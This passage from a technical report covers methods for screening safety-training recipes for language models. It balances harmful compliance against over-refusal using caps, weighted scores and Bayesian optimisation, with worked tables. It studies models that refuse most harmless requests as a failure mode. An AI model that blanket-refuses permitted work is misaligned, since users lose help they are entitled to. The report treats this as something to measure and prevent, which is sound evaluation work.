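The gain from a test is the expected rise in the best predicted weighted sum of the objectives, averaged over all possible weights. The search scores each test by dividing its gain by the budget it uses. An attack test with a gain of 0.02 that uses 20 units of the budget scores 0.001, and a test on harmless prompts with a gain of 0.004 that uses 1 unit scores 0.004. The search therefore runs the harmless prompts first, although the attack test's gain is five times as large.

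This arithmetic leaves out the training run, which both tests need. Suppose training takes 50 units and the gains from the two tests add together.

| | Attack test | Harmless prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Cost if the model is already trained | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Gain per unit of cost | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0011 |
| Cost if the model is not yet trained | 70 | 51 | 71 |
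| Gain per unit of cost | 0.00029 | 0.00008 | 0.00034 |

For an untrained recipe, running the harmless prompts alone is now the worst option and running both tests is the best. Buckingham and colleagues assume a fixed cost for each objective, so a developer who uses their rule has to count the training cost once and then lower the costs for that model. In practice, the developer trains the model, runs the harmless prompts, and runs the attack test only if the recipe is still worth considering, which would rule out a model that refuses 95% of harmless requests.

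Buckingham and colleagues tried their rule on two families of 100 synthetic problems, in which testing one objective used 1 unit of resources and testing the other used 10. They made the 1-unit objective harder to learn, either by having it change more quickly between neighbouring settings or by adding noise. Testing the objectives separately found good solutions with fewer resources in both families. The researchers expected this because separate testing helps most when the objective that takes fewer resources to test is the harder one to learn.

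Safety recipes may well fit that pattern. The seven versions that Kim and Kim trained barely differed on blunt attacks but varied widely on harmless prompts, so the harmless prompts were far more informative. A harder attack test would reduce that advantage.

Averaging over weights also mattered. When the search instead drew one random set of weights for each step, testing the objectives separately worked much less well. This is probably because some of the weights favoured the resource-intensive objective, so the search used resources on results that were already predictable.

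Sometimes the tests use different resources, for instance when people carry out the attacks and graphics cards handle the harmless prompts. Daulton found large gains from keeping every resource busy then. In a search for neural networks that were both accurate and fast, even random choices with separate tests of accuracy and speed beat a strong Bayesian method that waited for both results. But developers can measure a network's speed before training it, which they can't do with any safety test. When the tests did share resources, HVKG was the best method on three of four problems. It did poorly on the neural network search, as did every other method, probably because the surrogate fitted the data badly.

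### Starting from an expert's guess

*Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* introduces PriMO, which makes more limited use of short trials. It runs them only in an initial stage of successive halving, then passes only the full-length results to the surrogate. A misleading short run can therefore still affect which recipes get a full run, but it can't distort the surrogate's predictions.

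PriMO also lets experts say where they expect the best settings to be. For each objective, the expert supplies a *prior*, a probability distribution over the settings that would be best for that objective alone. Before each Bayesian trial, the method picks one objective at random and multiplies the acquisition score of every candidate by

(prior probability of the candidate)^γ, with γ = exp(−n²/d),

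where n is the number of Bayesian trials so far and d is the number of settings. In a quarter of the trials, chosen at random, it ignores the priors. The exponent shrinks quickly. With four settings, a candidate that the prior rates ten times as likely as another has a sixfold advantage when n is 1, but only a 4% advantage when n is 4.

The paper compares PriMO with other methods on eight deep-learning benchmarks, with prediction error and training cost as the objectives. The tests used 25 random seeds and a budget equal to 20 full evaluations. Averaged over good, bad and mixed priors, PriMO had the best final rank. When all the priors were bad, it started slowly but had almost caught up with the best competitors by the end. It also came first in a larger test with three objectives, which tuned the image-and-text model OpenCLIP. PriMO added little computation, since choosing a trial for a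 language model took about 10 seconds, while training and testing the model took more than two hours.

For safety recipes, an accurate prior for a single objective can be worse than no prior. Refusal-only data and the heaviest possible weight on refusing minimise harmful compliance, so an expert who correctly identifies the best settings for that objective will steer the search towards blanket refusal. Having no safety training minimises over-refusal. With these two priors, 37.5% of PriMO's Bayesian trials would be biased towards blanket refusal and another 37.5% towards a model that complies with everything. The priors' influence fades after a few trials, but those trials are a substantial share of a total budget of 20 full runs.

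A better prior would describe a good compromise, such as an even mix of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and the developer would use it for every objective. The paper acknowledges that priors based on an approximate Pareto front may be more useful than separate priors for each objective.

### Causal priors and data mixtures

*Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* (Hossen, Javidian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RESCUE, a method that gets its prior from data instead of an expert. RESCUE uses records of earlier runs to estimate which settings cause which outcomes. Suppose the data mixture caused over-refusal in some of a team's past recipes, and those recipes also tended to have high learning rates. A surrogate fitted to those records might wrongly attribute the over-refusal to the learning rate. RESCUE tries to separate the two effects, uses its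 estimates as the surrogate's starting predictions, and chooses trials with a version of HVKG that also accounts for them.

Hossen and colleagues tested RESCUE on eight problems with 20 runs each, including a robot navigation task with 26 settings and two constraints. On the two synthetic problems, HVKG and ordinary EHVI did nearly as well as RESCUE. RESCUE was better on the other six, and its advantage grew with the number of settings and constraints. It also used more of its budget on low-fidelity trials than its competitors. The trust method often failed to find any solution that met the constraints, which is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to cap over-refusal.

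The results depend on roughly correct causal estimates. RESCUE assumes that the records include every common cause of the variables, and Hossen and colleagues warn that an overconfident wrong prior can bias the surrogate. A safety team's records may be particularly weak on recipes that produce heavy refusal, because teams tend to abandon them before testing them properly.

*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to safety recipes, because it searched over data mixtures for language models, with model size as the fidelity. The instruction-tuning experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on 200,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection. The search used almost only small models at first, then a mix of sizes, and finally mostly large ones. It found the best mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model more than 500%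 faster than RegMix, an earlier method that predicts a mixture's effect with a simple fitted formula.

Such a search can take a lot of computation. The same paper's abstract describes a released dataset of 460 training runs that took over 13,000 GPU hours, or about 28 per run, though its introduction gives the number of runs as more than 900. ADMIRE-BayesOpt has only one objective, the unweighted average error over all the validation tests. Applied unchanged to a safety screen, it could give almost the same score to recipes with opposite failures, as the summary score of Xue and colleagues did. A developer could keep its surrogate over mixtures and model sizes but would have to fit a separate one for each objective.

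### Why some refusers need a full trial

A multi-fidelity surrogate can correct a biased low-fidelity score only where full trials have revealed the bias, and low-fidelity safety scores tend to be most misleading for the recipes that refuse most. This is clearest with short runs. When Zbib and colleagues trained Qwen 7B with 30% refusals, over-refusal rose by only 6.5 points after checkpoint 50, but with refusals alone it rose by 76.5 points between steps 10 and 100.

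Suppose a search has done full runs only for recipes with up to 30% refusals, and over-refusal rose by about 7 points from the short run to the full run in each. The surrogate will probably fit a long length scale to this rise, because it hardly varied between recipes. When a short run of the refusal-only recipe then shows 18% over-refusal, the surrogate predicts about 25% for the full run, but the true figure is about 95%. The product formula makes this error worse, because it starts from the same correlation between short and full runs for every recipe.

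A search that does only full runs from then on, like the second stage of PriMO, would discover the mistake as soon as it tried the recipe. HVKG may miss it, because if the surrogate predicts the full result with little uncertainty, a full run is expected to add little information and the search will use its budget elsewhere. Daulton's procedure also picks the final set of recipes from the surrogate's predictions, so it could recommend the refusal-only recipe at a predicted 25% without anyone having trained it in full.

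Short runs understate over-refusal, which makes the surrogate's predictions wrong. A strict reference point or a cap doesn't solve this, since both act on those predictions. They can even make the error harder to correct. Once the surrogate predicts that a recipe's over-refusal will be too high, the search assigns little value to testing that recipe or its neighbours, so it rarely collects the results that would show how large the understatement is.

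The developer therefore has to add some refusal-heavy recipes to the first set of full trials by hand. One should contain only refusals, and one or two others should contain perhaps 50% or 70%, so that the surrogate can learn roughly where over-refusal starts to climb. These trials need the expensive judge as well as the full training length, because the cheap judge has its own bias. However, the refusal-only models that Zbib and colleagues trained collapsed early, so a developer can stop such a run once over-refusal has levelled off near its maximum and enter that figure as the full result.

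A Gaussian process may fit a sudden collapse in results poorly, because a length scale short enough to capture it can be too short for the rest of the recipes, where results change gradually.

### When the extra complexity pays off

Do and Zhang recommend multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation whenever full trials are resource-intensive and less demanding approximations exist. This advice seems too broad, since it would cover every safety screen. Hossen and colleagues note that when the approximations are poor, ordinary Bayesian optimisation with full trials can do better on the same budget. Daulton cites a study that extended two multi-fidelity methods to several objectives and found that EHVI with full trials beat both.

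The best way to choose a method is probably by the number of full runs a team can do. The 27-recipe search described earlier takes 81 units with saved models, the same as three full runs. Three full runs are far too few to show how the discrepancy varies between recipes on three objectives, so a team limited to that much compute should use successive halving with a cap on over-refusal. Twenty or more full runs, as in the PriMO experiments, give a surrogate enough data to be useful. For a team between those two levels, it is reasonable to run successive halving first and use the remaining full runs for Bayesian optimisation near the survivors. In the PriMO experiments, starting with successive halving gave a clear early advantage, but it lasted only when the later stage was also well designed.

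Bayesian optimisation is less useful when the main choice is among six training methods, because results for one method may help little in predicting results for the others. It also uses earlier results to choose later trials, so a team with 27 idle machines gains less from it than a team with two. But a team that screens new recipes for the same model every month can keep adding results to one surrogate, while successive halving starts from nothing each time.

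A developer can check whether a surrogate is ready for choosing recipes by leaving out one full run at a time and predicting its results from the rest. At least one of the runs left out should have produced a model that refuses heavily. If the surrogate predicts 25% over-refusal for a model that refuses 95% of harmless requests, it isn't ready, however well it predicts the other runs.

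## Setting the trade-off with caps, weights and reference points

The developer has to decide how many pointless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, because no search method can work that out. The developer then expresses the decision in a form the software can use, such as weights, a combined score, caps or a reference point. These forms often give similar results for ordinary recipes, and differ most on recipes that are excellent on one measure and terrible on another, such as those that make the model refuse everything.

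### Weights

A weighted sum sets a fixed trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal. If harmful compliance counts ten times as much as over-refusal, the developer will accept up to ten more points of over-refusal to remove one point of harmful compliance. The table shows results for the nine invented recipes under equal weights, ten-to-one weights, and two combined scores that the next subsection explains. Lower is better for the weighted sums, and higher is better for the combined scores.

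| Recipe | Equal weights | Ten to one | Harmonic mean | Worse success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.5 | 8.6 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| B | 25.0 | 6.2 | 0.679 | 0.52 |
| C | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.857 | 0.78 |
| D | 10.5 | 9.3 | 0.895 | 0.88 |
| E | 11.5 | 15.2 | 0.883 | 0.84 |
| F | 17.0 | 27.6 | 0.810 | 0.70 |
| G | 21.0 | 9.5 | 0.765 | 0.65 |
| H | 17.0 | 14.5 | 0.829 | 0.80 |
| I | 19.5 | 23.2 | 0.802 | 0.76 |

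If the screen keeps three recipes, equal weights select D, E and C. Weighting harmful compliance ten times as heavily as over-refusal selects B, C and A, the blanket refuser. At that ratio, A's 95 points of over-refusal count only as much as 9.5 points of harmful compliance. A takes third place from D once the ratio passes about 9.2 to one, and it ranks first above 23.5 to one.

A developer can arrive at such a ratio by sensible-looking reasoning. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a pointless refusal. The ratio of the weights should then be

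(0.001 × 10,000) / (0.999 × 1) ≈ 10.

Nobody knows the damage figure to within a factor of three, and tripling it would rank A first. Using a fixed weight for over-refusal is also wrong in principle, because not every added point is equally harmful. A model that refuses 10% of harmless requests is more annoying than one that refuses 5%, but people will still use it, whereas hardly anyone will use a model that refuses 95%.

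### Combined scores

The harmonic mean makes it much harder for one excellent rate to compensate for a terrible one. Let s be the share of harmful requests that get no harmful help, and a the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Then

harmonic mean = 2 × s × a / (s + a).

Recipe A has s = 1 and a = 0.05, which give an ordinary average of 0.525 but a harmonic mean of only 0.095. The three places go to D (0.895), E (0.883) and C (0.857).

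Li and colleagues rank their safety datasets by this harmonic mean, which they call the F1 score. Among the eight datasets they tried on Llama, their own small LIS set comes first with 82.3 out of 100. The four TRIDENT sets, which were the safest and refused the most, come last with 64.3 to 67.8. The random subset of WildJailbreak comes fourth with 71.5, so a screen that kept the top half would keep it, even though the model trained on it gave unsafe responses to about a third of the jailbreak prompts in two of the benchmarks. The harmonic mean treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad, so it screens out models that refuse everything more reliably than models that give too much harmful help.

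A weighted version corrects for this:

weighted harmonic mean = 1 / (w/s + (1 − w)/a).

With harmful compliance again at ten times the weight (w = 10/11), this keeps C, D and B, and A comes last with 0.37. A developer who cares much more about harm than about refusals can therefore weight harm more heavily without promoting A.

Taking the worse of the two success rates is stricter still. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a similar minimum in a training reward. A reward model scores each response for safety, utility and honesty, and on harmless prompts the minimum prevents a high safety score from making up for low utility. A screen that uses the minimum keeps D, E and H. It selects H over C because H's minimum is 0.80 and C's is 0.78, even though D is better than H on both measures, so a developer who uses the minimum should remove dominated recipes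 first.

Each of these scores must include helpfulness to screen out the evasive recipe J. On harmful compliance and over-refusal alone, J's harmonic mean is 0.985, the highest of any recipe. If J's answers win 20% of comparisons with the original model's answers and D's win 50%, the harmonic mean of all three numbers is 0.43 for J and 0.71 for D.

### Caps

A cap excludes any recipe that exceeds it, however good its other results are. With caps of 20% on harmful compliance and 25% on over-refusal, C, D, E and H stay in the search. D dominates H, which leaves C, D and E for the three places. A is excluded even though it never complied with a harmful request, because its over-refusal rate is 70 points above the cap.

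The same 25% cap on over-refusal would remove two real models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). SafePATH and STAR-1, safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, both got a perfect safety score when the harmful request was stated directly, so a screen that used only direct requests would rate both as perfect. But on the harmless prompts of XSTest, over-refusal rose from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4%.

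The developer has to apply the caps before ranking. Sorting the recipes into fronts and then using crowding distance promotes A, F and B, and applying the caps afterwards would remove all three, leaving nothing to train. If the caps come first, preferring extremes does little damage, because the most extreme recipes left are C, which refuses 22% of harmless requests, and E, which gives harmful help in 16% of cases.

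Sometimes too few recipes meet the caps to fill the available places. Only D meets caps of 10% and 15%, for example. The developer can then spend the spare compute on new recipes or promote the recipes that came closest, which are E (6 points over on harmful compliance) and C (7 points over on over-refusal). Promoting near misses makes sense on early rungs, where the rates are still changing, but not on the last one.

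Some developers may find an exchange rate easier to state than a cap. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, show how to turn one into the other. They call the steep and flat ends of a front "practically irrelevant", because a tiny gain on one objective there costs a great deal on another. Their method works as follows for a developer who will never give up more than four points on one rate to gain one on the other:

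1. Find the best recipe with harmful compliance weighted four to one. This is C.
2. Find the best recipe with the weights reversed. This is E.
3. Take the worse value of the two on each objective. This gives limits of 16% harmful compliance and 22% over-refusal.

C, D and E are again the only points on the front within those limits. Moving from B to A adds 23.5 points of over-refusal for each point of harmful compliance it removes, far beyond the limit. The method needs at most two weighted searches per objective, so it takes little compute when a surrogate is available.

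Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp also rescale each objective to the range it covers on the front. This makes sense when the objectives have different units, but here it gives a worse result. The over-refusal range is 91 points because of A, so each point counts for less after rescaling, and the same four-to-one limit then gives caps of 9% on harmful compliance and 48% on over-refusal. Both rates are already percentages, so the developer should not rescale them.

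### Moving the reference point

In searches that maximise hypervolume, the reference point acts much like a cap. The table shows how much hypervolume the front would lose if each recipe were removed on its own, using two reference points.

| Recipe removed | Loss, measured to (100, 100) | Loss, measured to (20, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 141 | 0 |
| C | 104 | 12 |
| D | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 20 |
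| F | 210 | 0 |
| Total hypervolume of the front | 9,116 | 175 |

With the reference point at 100% on both rates, F adds the most, because it alone covers a long strip of outcomes that nobody wants, with 30% to 100% harmful compliance and slightly fewer refusals than E. With the reference point at the caps, D adds by far the most, and A, B and F add nothing.

The standard advice would give a different reference point. Tu, Gandy and colleagues report in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) that the general guidance is to put it slightly beyond the worst values of the objectives. For the invented front, that means just beyond 30% harmful compliance and 95% over-refusal, so the blanket refuser's score would set the over-refusal limit. A new recipe with 0% harmful compliance and 80% over-refusal would then add more hypervolume than a useful one with 7% and 14%.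 With the reference point at (20, 25), only the useful recipe adds any. Daulton and colleagues assume that the decision maker specifies the reference point, which is the better rule here.

Tu and colleagues also warn that hypervolume depends on the scale of each objective. A fall in harmful compliance from 20% to 19% counts the same as a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second halves the number of harmful answers. A developer who cares about proportional reductions can measure harmful compliance on a logarithmic scale. With the reference point at (20, 25), D still adds the most hypervolume, but C moves ahead of E. With a loose reference point, the logarithmic scale would give A an infinite hypervolume, because the logarithm of 0% is minus infinity.

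### Caps inside an acquisition function

Bayesian optimisation has to apply caps to recipes that nobody has trained yet, so it uses the surrogate to estimate the probability that a recipe will meet a cap. Daulton and colleagues count the hypervolume a possible result would add only if that result also meets every cap, and then average over the possible results. When the surrogate treats the capped measurement as independent of the objectives, this comes to

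score = (expected hypervolume improvement) × (probability of meeting the cap).

Yang, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition*, describe this weighting as typical of standard frameworks, including BoTorch.

Suppose a developer requires the safety-trained model's answers to beat the original model's in at least 45% of comparisons. A minimum works like a cap with the sign reversed. Each prediction below has a standard deviation of 5 points.

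| Recipe | Predicted win rate (%) | Probability of at least 45% | Expected hypervolume improvement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement | 50 | 84% | 30 | 25 |
| Large improvement, weaker answers | 40 | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| Evasive recipe J | 25 | 0.003% | 262 | 0.008 |

J would add more hypervolume than the whole existing front has when measured to (20, 25), yet the search would almost never choose it.

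If the reference point already sits at the cap on harmful compliance or over-refusal, this multiplication is unnecessary, because results beyond the cap add no hypervolume. Multiplying as well would penalise the same risk twice. The probability is useful for limits on measurements that are not objectives, such as the minimum win rate here.

### Searching the whole front or only the wanted part

Several papers from 2026 disagree about how much of the front a search should cover. Jiang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front*, argue that a search with few trials should aim for one very good compromise, because the decision maker will deploy only one solution and, with ten objectives, even a coarse picture of the front takes 220 points. Their method, SPMO, looks for the solution closest to an ideal outcome that no solution can beat. If the ideal is 0%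 harmful compliance and 0% over-refusal, the closest invented recipes are D, E and C.

The experiments compared SPMO with six other methods on seven problems with four or five objectives, allowing 200 trials per search and repeating each search 30 times. SPMO got closest to the ideal on every problem, as expected, since it optimises for that. More impressively, each of the other methods had a significantly lower hypervolume than SPMO for its whole set of solutions on at least three of the seven problems, even though SPMO isn't designed to cover the front. With three objectives, however, the differences in the quality of the best solution were relatively small. A safety screen usually has three objectives, so the experiments give only weak support for using SPMO there.

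Yang and colleagues want an even spread of solutions along the front. They point out that maximising hypervolume crowds solutions into the steep parts of a front and leaves few in the flat parts. Their method, STAGE-BO, finds the point on the predicted front that is farthest from any existing result. It then uses that point's coordinates to cap all objectives but one, and optimises the remaining one. The caps change from trial to trial so that new results fill the gaps along the front.

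Across the whole invented front, the widest gap lies between A and B, so the method's next target would be a recipe that refuses about 70% of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues also let the user restrict the search to a box of acceptable outcomes. Inside the 20% and 25% caps, the widest gap lies between C and D, so the next target would be roughly 7% harmful compliance and 17% over-refusal, which is a much better use of a training run.

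Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, object to filtering options by dominance before anyone has stated a preference. They constructed six small design problems, each with two measurements and up to two people who had preferences about them. In some problems, the option that best fitted everyone's preferences was on none of the possible fronts, so choosing from the fronts afterwards could not find it. This happens when people prefer a value in the middle of a range or disagree about which direction is better.

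Their objection hardly affects harmful compliance and over-refusal, because everyone wants less of both, so nobody would prefer a dominated recipe. It does apply to borderline requests, such as questions about how a known piece of malware works. A security company may want the model to answer these, while a school may want it to refuse. Minimising or maximising refusals on these requests would be wrong for one of them, so each should set an acceptable range for the refusal rate instead.

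Searching evenly within the caps is probably the best policy for a safety screen, because aiming for a single compromise fixes the trade-off too early. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) similarly criticizes single-compromise methods for usually assuming one fixed preference although users differ. Jiang and colleagues themselves accept that exploring the front can help people refine what they want. Testing a few different recipes within the caps lets people do this without using compute on models that nobody would deploy.

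### What a stricter requirement costs

Zbib and colleagues show that changing a threshold by a few percentage points can make a large difference. For each of their five models, they looked for the tested run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while refusing at least 85%, 90% or 95% of harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the selected run refused at the 90% and 95% thresholds.

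| Model | At least 90% (%) | At least 95% (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 8B | 22.0 | 31.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6 | 27.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6 | 30.4 | 7.8 |
| Fanar 9B | 14.0 | no run qualified | – |

Raising the requirement from 85% to 90% increases over-refusal by 4.6 points for Fanar but doesn't change it for the other four models, where the same run meets both requirements. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 points for those four models, and no Fanar run qualifies. A seemingly small increase in the requirement can therefore make a usable model barely usable.

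The largest of these increases in over-refusal is partly an accident of which runs the team tested. One ALLaM run refused 24.3% of harmless prompts but missed the 95% requirement by 0.2 points, refusing 94.8% of harmful ones. If it had qualified, ALLaM's increase would have been about 8 points, similar to the others. Developers should check for near misses before concluding that a requirement greatly increases over-refusal.

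The threshold can also determine whether a training stage is worthwhile. Adding DPO to the best Qwen 7B run reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7% and refusals of harmful ones from 92.4% to 89.5%. A developer would accept that change if the model had to refuse at least 89% of harmful prompts, but not if it had to refuse 90%.

These requirements concern refusals. A safety screen should instead cap harmful compliance, or it will penalise recipes that redirect users safely.

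### Who should set the caps, and when

Zbib and colleagues leave the target to the deployment owner, whoever is responsible for the finished product. That seems right, because the owner knows who will use the model and bears the consequences of both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The team that develops the recipes should advise on what is achievable but not set the target, because it has an interest in seeing its own recipes pass.

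The owner should set the caps before the search, because a search can't concentrate on the acceptable region until someone has defined it. Setting them early also makes it harder for a team that likes B to decide, after seeing the results, that 50% over-refusal is tolerable on such difficult prompts. If no recipe meets the caps, as happened with Fanar at 95%, the owner should choose which one to relax and record the change. A table like the one above can inform that decision by showing what slightly looser or stricter limits would have selected.

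A cap on over-refusal means little unless the test is specified. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 4.22% on XSTest. It would fail a 10% cap on OR-Bench but pass on XSTest. To avoid choosing a number blindly, the owner can test a model people already use on the same prompts and set the cap relative to its result.

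An average refusal rate can also hide much worse treatment of one group of users. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. This model would pass a 10% cap on the average. If the product will serve the affected users, the owner should also cap the refusal rate for each group.

### Severity and deployment

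Harmful compliance counts every harmful answer equally, whether it repeats a stereotype or gives instructions for building a weapon. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, uses a finer scale. A clearly harmful response scores −2, a mildly harmful one −1, a stock refusal 0, and a well-explained refusal up to 2. A model that gives a stock refusal to every request therefore scores 0 for safety.

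Averaging these scores would bring back the problem with weights, because one excellent refusal would cancel out one set of dangerous instructions. Separate caps for each level of harm avoid this. An owner might allow 10% mildly harmful answers but only 0.5% clearly harmful ones. Suppose two recipes both have 9% harmful compliance, all of it mild in the first but a third of it clearly harmful in the second. The first recipe passes, and the second fails because 3% of its answers are clearly harmful.

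The deployment changes the caps too. A general assistant that has to discuss medicine, law and news needs a tight cap on over-refusal. A model that anonymous users can reach, and that can act on other computer systems, needs a tighter cap on harmful compliance. When a separate filter checks the model's output, the owner may be able to loosen that cap, but only after testing the model and filter together. Zbib and colleagues added a filter to their five fine-tuned models, and refusals of harmful prompts fell in four of them. (The filter, Llama Guard 3, doesn't officially support Arabic, so a better-suited one might have helped.)

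### When the over-refusal cap is too tight

A developer who worries about blanket refusal may set a very low cap on over-refusal and end up choosing a recipe that complies with too many harmful requests. A 5% cap on its own removes every invented recipe except F, which gives harmful help in 30% of cases. Al Hasan and Biswas found the same pattern among real models on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
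|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

A 0.5% cap on over-refusal would keep only DeepSeek-R1-7B, the most harmful model in the table. It would remove Qwen-2.5-7B, which refuses slightly more often and almost never gives harmful help. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was only −0.03, so a good result on one is no evidence about the other. (These are finished models from many developers. Recipes for a single model will probably show a clearer trade-off.)

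The remedy is to set both caps together and make neither much tighter than the product requires. By itself, a 1% cap on harmful compliance would leave only A. Adding a 25% cap on over-refusal would rule out A as well, which would at least show that none of the recipes meets both caps.

### A check against drift

Even well-chosen caps can stop working during a search. A provider may update the model that judges the responses, someone may replace the test prompts, or a developer may adjust a weight to keep a favourite recipe from being eliminated. As a safeguard, the developer can include two controls on every rung: a blanket refuser, such as the fake recipe described earlier that gives every prompt the same refusal, and the base model before safety training. If the ranking would promote either control, the developer stops the search and finds out why.

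Neither control needs any training. The developer tests them with the same prompts and judge as the other recipes and ranks them in the same list, but doesn't let them use up places.

In the invented example, A can serve as the blanket refuser. Suppose the base model has 60% harmful compliance and 1% over-refusal. These are the results with three places:

| Ranking rule | Control that would be promoted |
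|---|---|
| Equal weights | neither |
| Ten-to-one weights | the blanket refuser |
| Harmonic mean | neither |
| Fronts, then crowding distance | both |
| Hypervolume lost, measured to (100, 100) | the base model |
| Hypervolume lost, measured to (20, 25) | neither |
| Caps of 20% and 25% | neither |

Hypervolume with a reference point of (100, 100) gives A very little credit. A developer who checked only for blanket refusal would therefore think the rule was safe and miss the opposite fault, which shows up in the base model's result.

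When the check fails, the developer should read some of the promoted control's responses to see whether they were scored correctly. If they weren't, the problem is in the judge or the prompts. Otherwise it is in the weights, caps or reference point, and the developer can adjust these and re-rank the saved results without retraining. Recording how far each control falls below the last promoted recipe also helps, because a shrinking gap is an early warning that a control may be promoted.

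The two controls catch only extreme failures. A ranking that rejects a model with 95% over-refusal may still promote one with 45%. Neither control is evasive, so the other fake recipe, which always returns the same vague paragraph, can serve as a third.

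## Noise, sample size and confirming the winners

A 25% cap on over-refusal is easy to apply to the invented recipes because the table gives their true rates. A developer with real recipes has only measured rates, and a rate measured on a few dozen prompts can be far from the true rate. The search also promotes recipes because they measured well, so measurement error tends to make the winners look better than they are.

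### What a small test can show

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The simplest textbook formula fails at the extremes. For zero failures in 16 prompts it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this. If k of n responses fail, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the interval is

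(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Measured rate (%) | 95% Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 harmful requests get harmful help | 0 | 0–19.4 |
| 1 of 218 harmful requests gets harmful help | 0.5 | 0.1–2.6 |
| 4 of 34 harmless requests refused | 11.8 | 4.7–26.6 |
| 17 of 184 harmless requests refused | 9.2 | 5.8–14.3 |

A model with a perfect score on 16 prompts could therefore still give harmful help in nearly one case in five. The last two rows come from the same model, version 4 of Manacá, first in the quick test and then in the larger one that Menezes and colleagues used for their final comparison. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many prompts.

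Suppose 27 recipes each truly comply with 10% of harmful requests. Each has a 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, chance of complying with none of 16 harmful prompts, so about five of the 27 will get a perfect score. If the screen ranks recipes by harmful compliance, those five will fill more than half of the nine places on the next rung, although they are no better than the other 22.

### Why the front looks better than it is

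Testing each recipe on more prompts shrinks this bias but doesn't remove it. With 100 prompts each, the best of those 27 identical recipes would typically score 4% or 5%, about half its true rate. Trying more recipes makes the bias worse, because with 100 recipes instead of 27 there are more chances for one to get an unusually low score by luck.

A Pareto front has the same problem on every objective, since a lucky result on any of them can put a recipe on the front. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect by tuning a classifier on credit data for two conflicting kinds of accuracy. They found the front on the selection data, then measured its settings again on new data. Some of those settings now dominated others, so they calculated a best-case hypervolume from the settings that were still undominated and a worst-case hypervolume from those that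 had turned out worst.

| Settings tried | Hypervolume, selection data | New data, best case | New data, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

As the search grew from 200 to 500 settings, the front kept improving on the selection data while the worst case fell. Picking from the larger search could easily have led to a worse setting.

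*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often this does real damage, using large collections of published tuning runs with a single objective. In about 60% of the runs, the final choice did as well on new data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. But in about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried. The problem was most serious with small datasets, which is a concern for a safety test with only 16 prompts.

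Small tests also distort the ends of the front. The blanket refuser A is on the invented front because no other recipe reaches 0% harmful compliance. On 16 harmful prompts, however, B has a 72% chance of measuring 0%, C has 44% and D has 22%, and any of them would then dominate A. If the results are independent, at least one of the other eight recipes dominates A about 93% of the time. The developer might conclude that the ranking already excludes blanket refusers, then find A back on the front in a test with 200 prompts, so the cap on over-refusal is needed at every sample size.

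### Manacá's search for the best mixture

In their scan of the share of ordinary data, Menezes and colleagues trained six models with 10% to 60%, each on the same 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful ones, and gave every model the quick test. The table shows five of the six. (The over-refusal count for 30% follows from the combined score that the paper gives.)

| Ordinary data (%) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Interval for over-refusal (%) | Harmonic mean |
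|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 | 19.1–49.2 | 80.7 |
| 30 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 | 6.4–30.1 | 92.1 |
| 40 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 | 3.0–23.0 | 92.5 |
| 50 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 | 1.6–19.1 | 90.7 |
| 60 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 | 4.7–26.6 | 90.9 |

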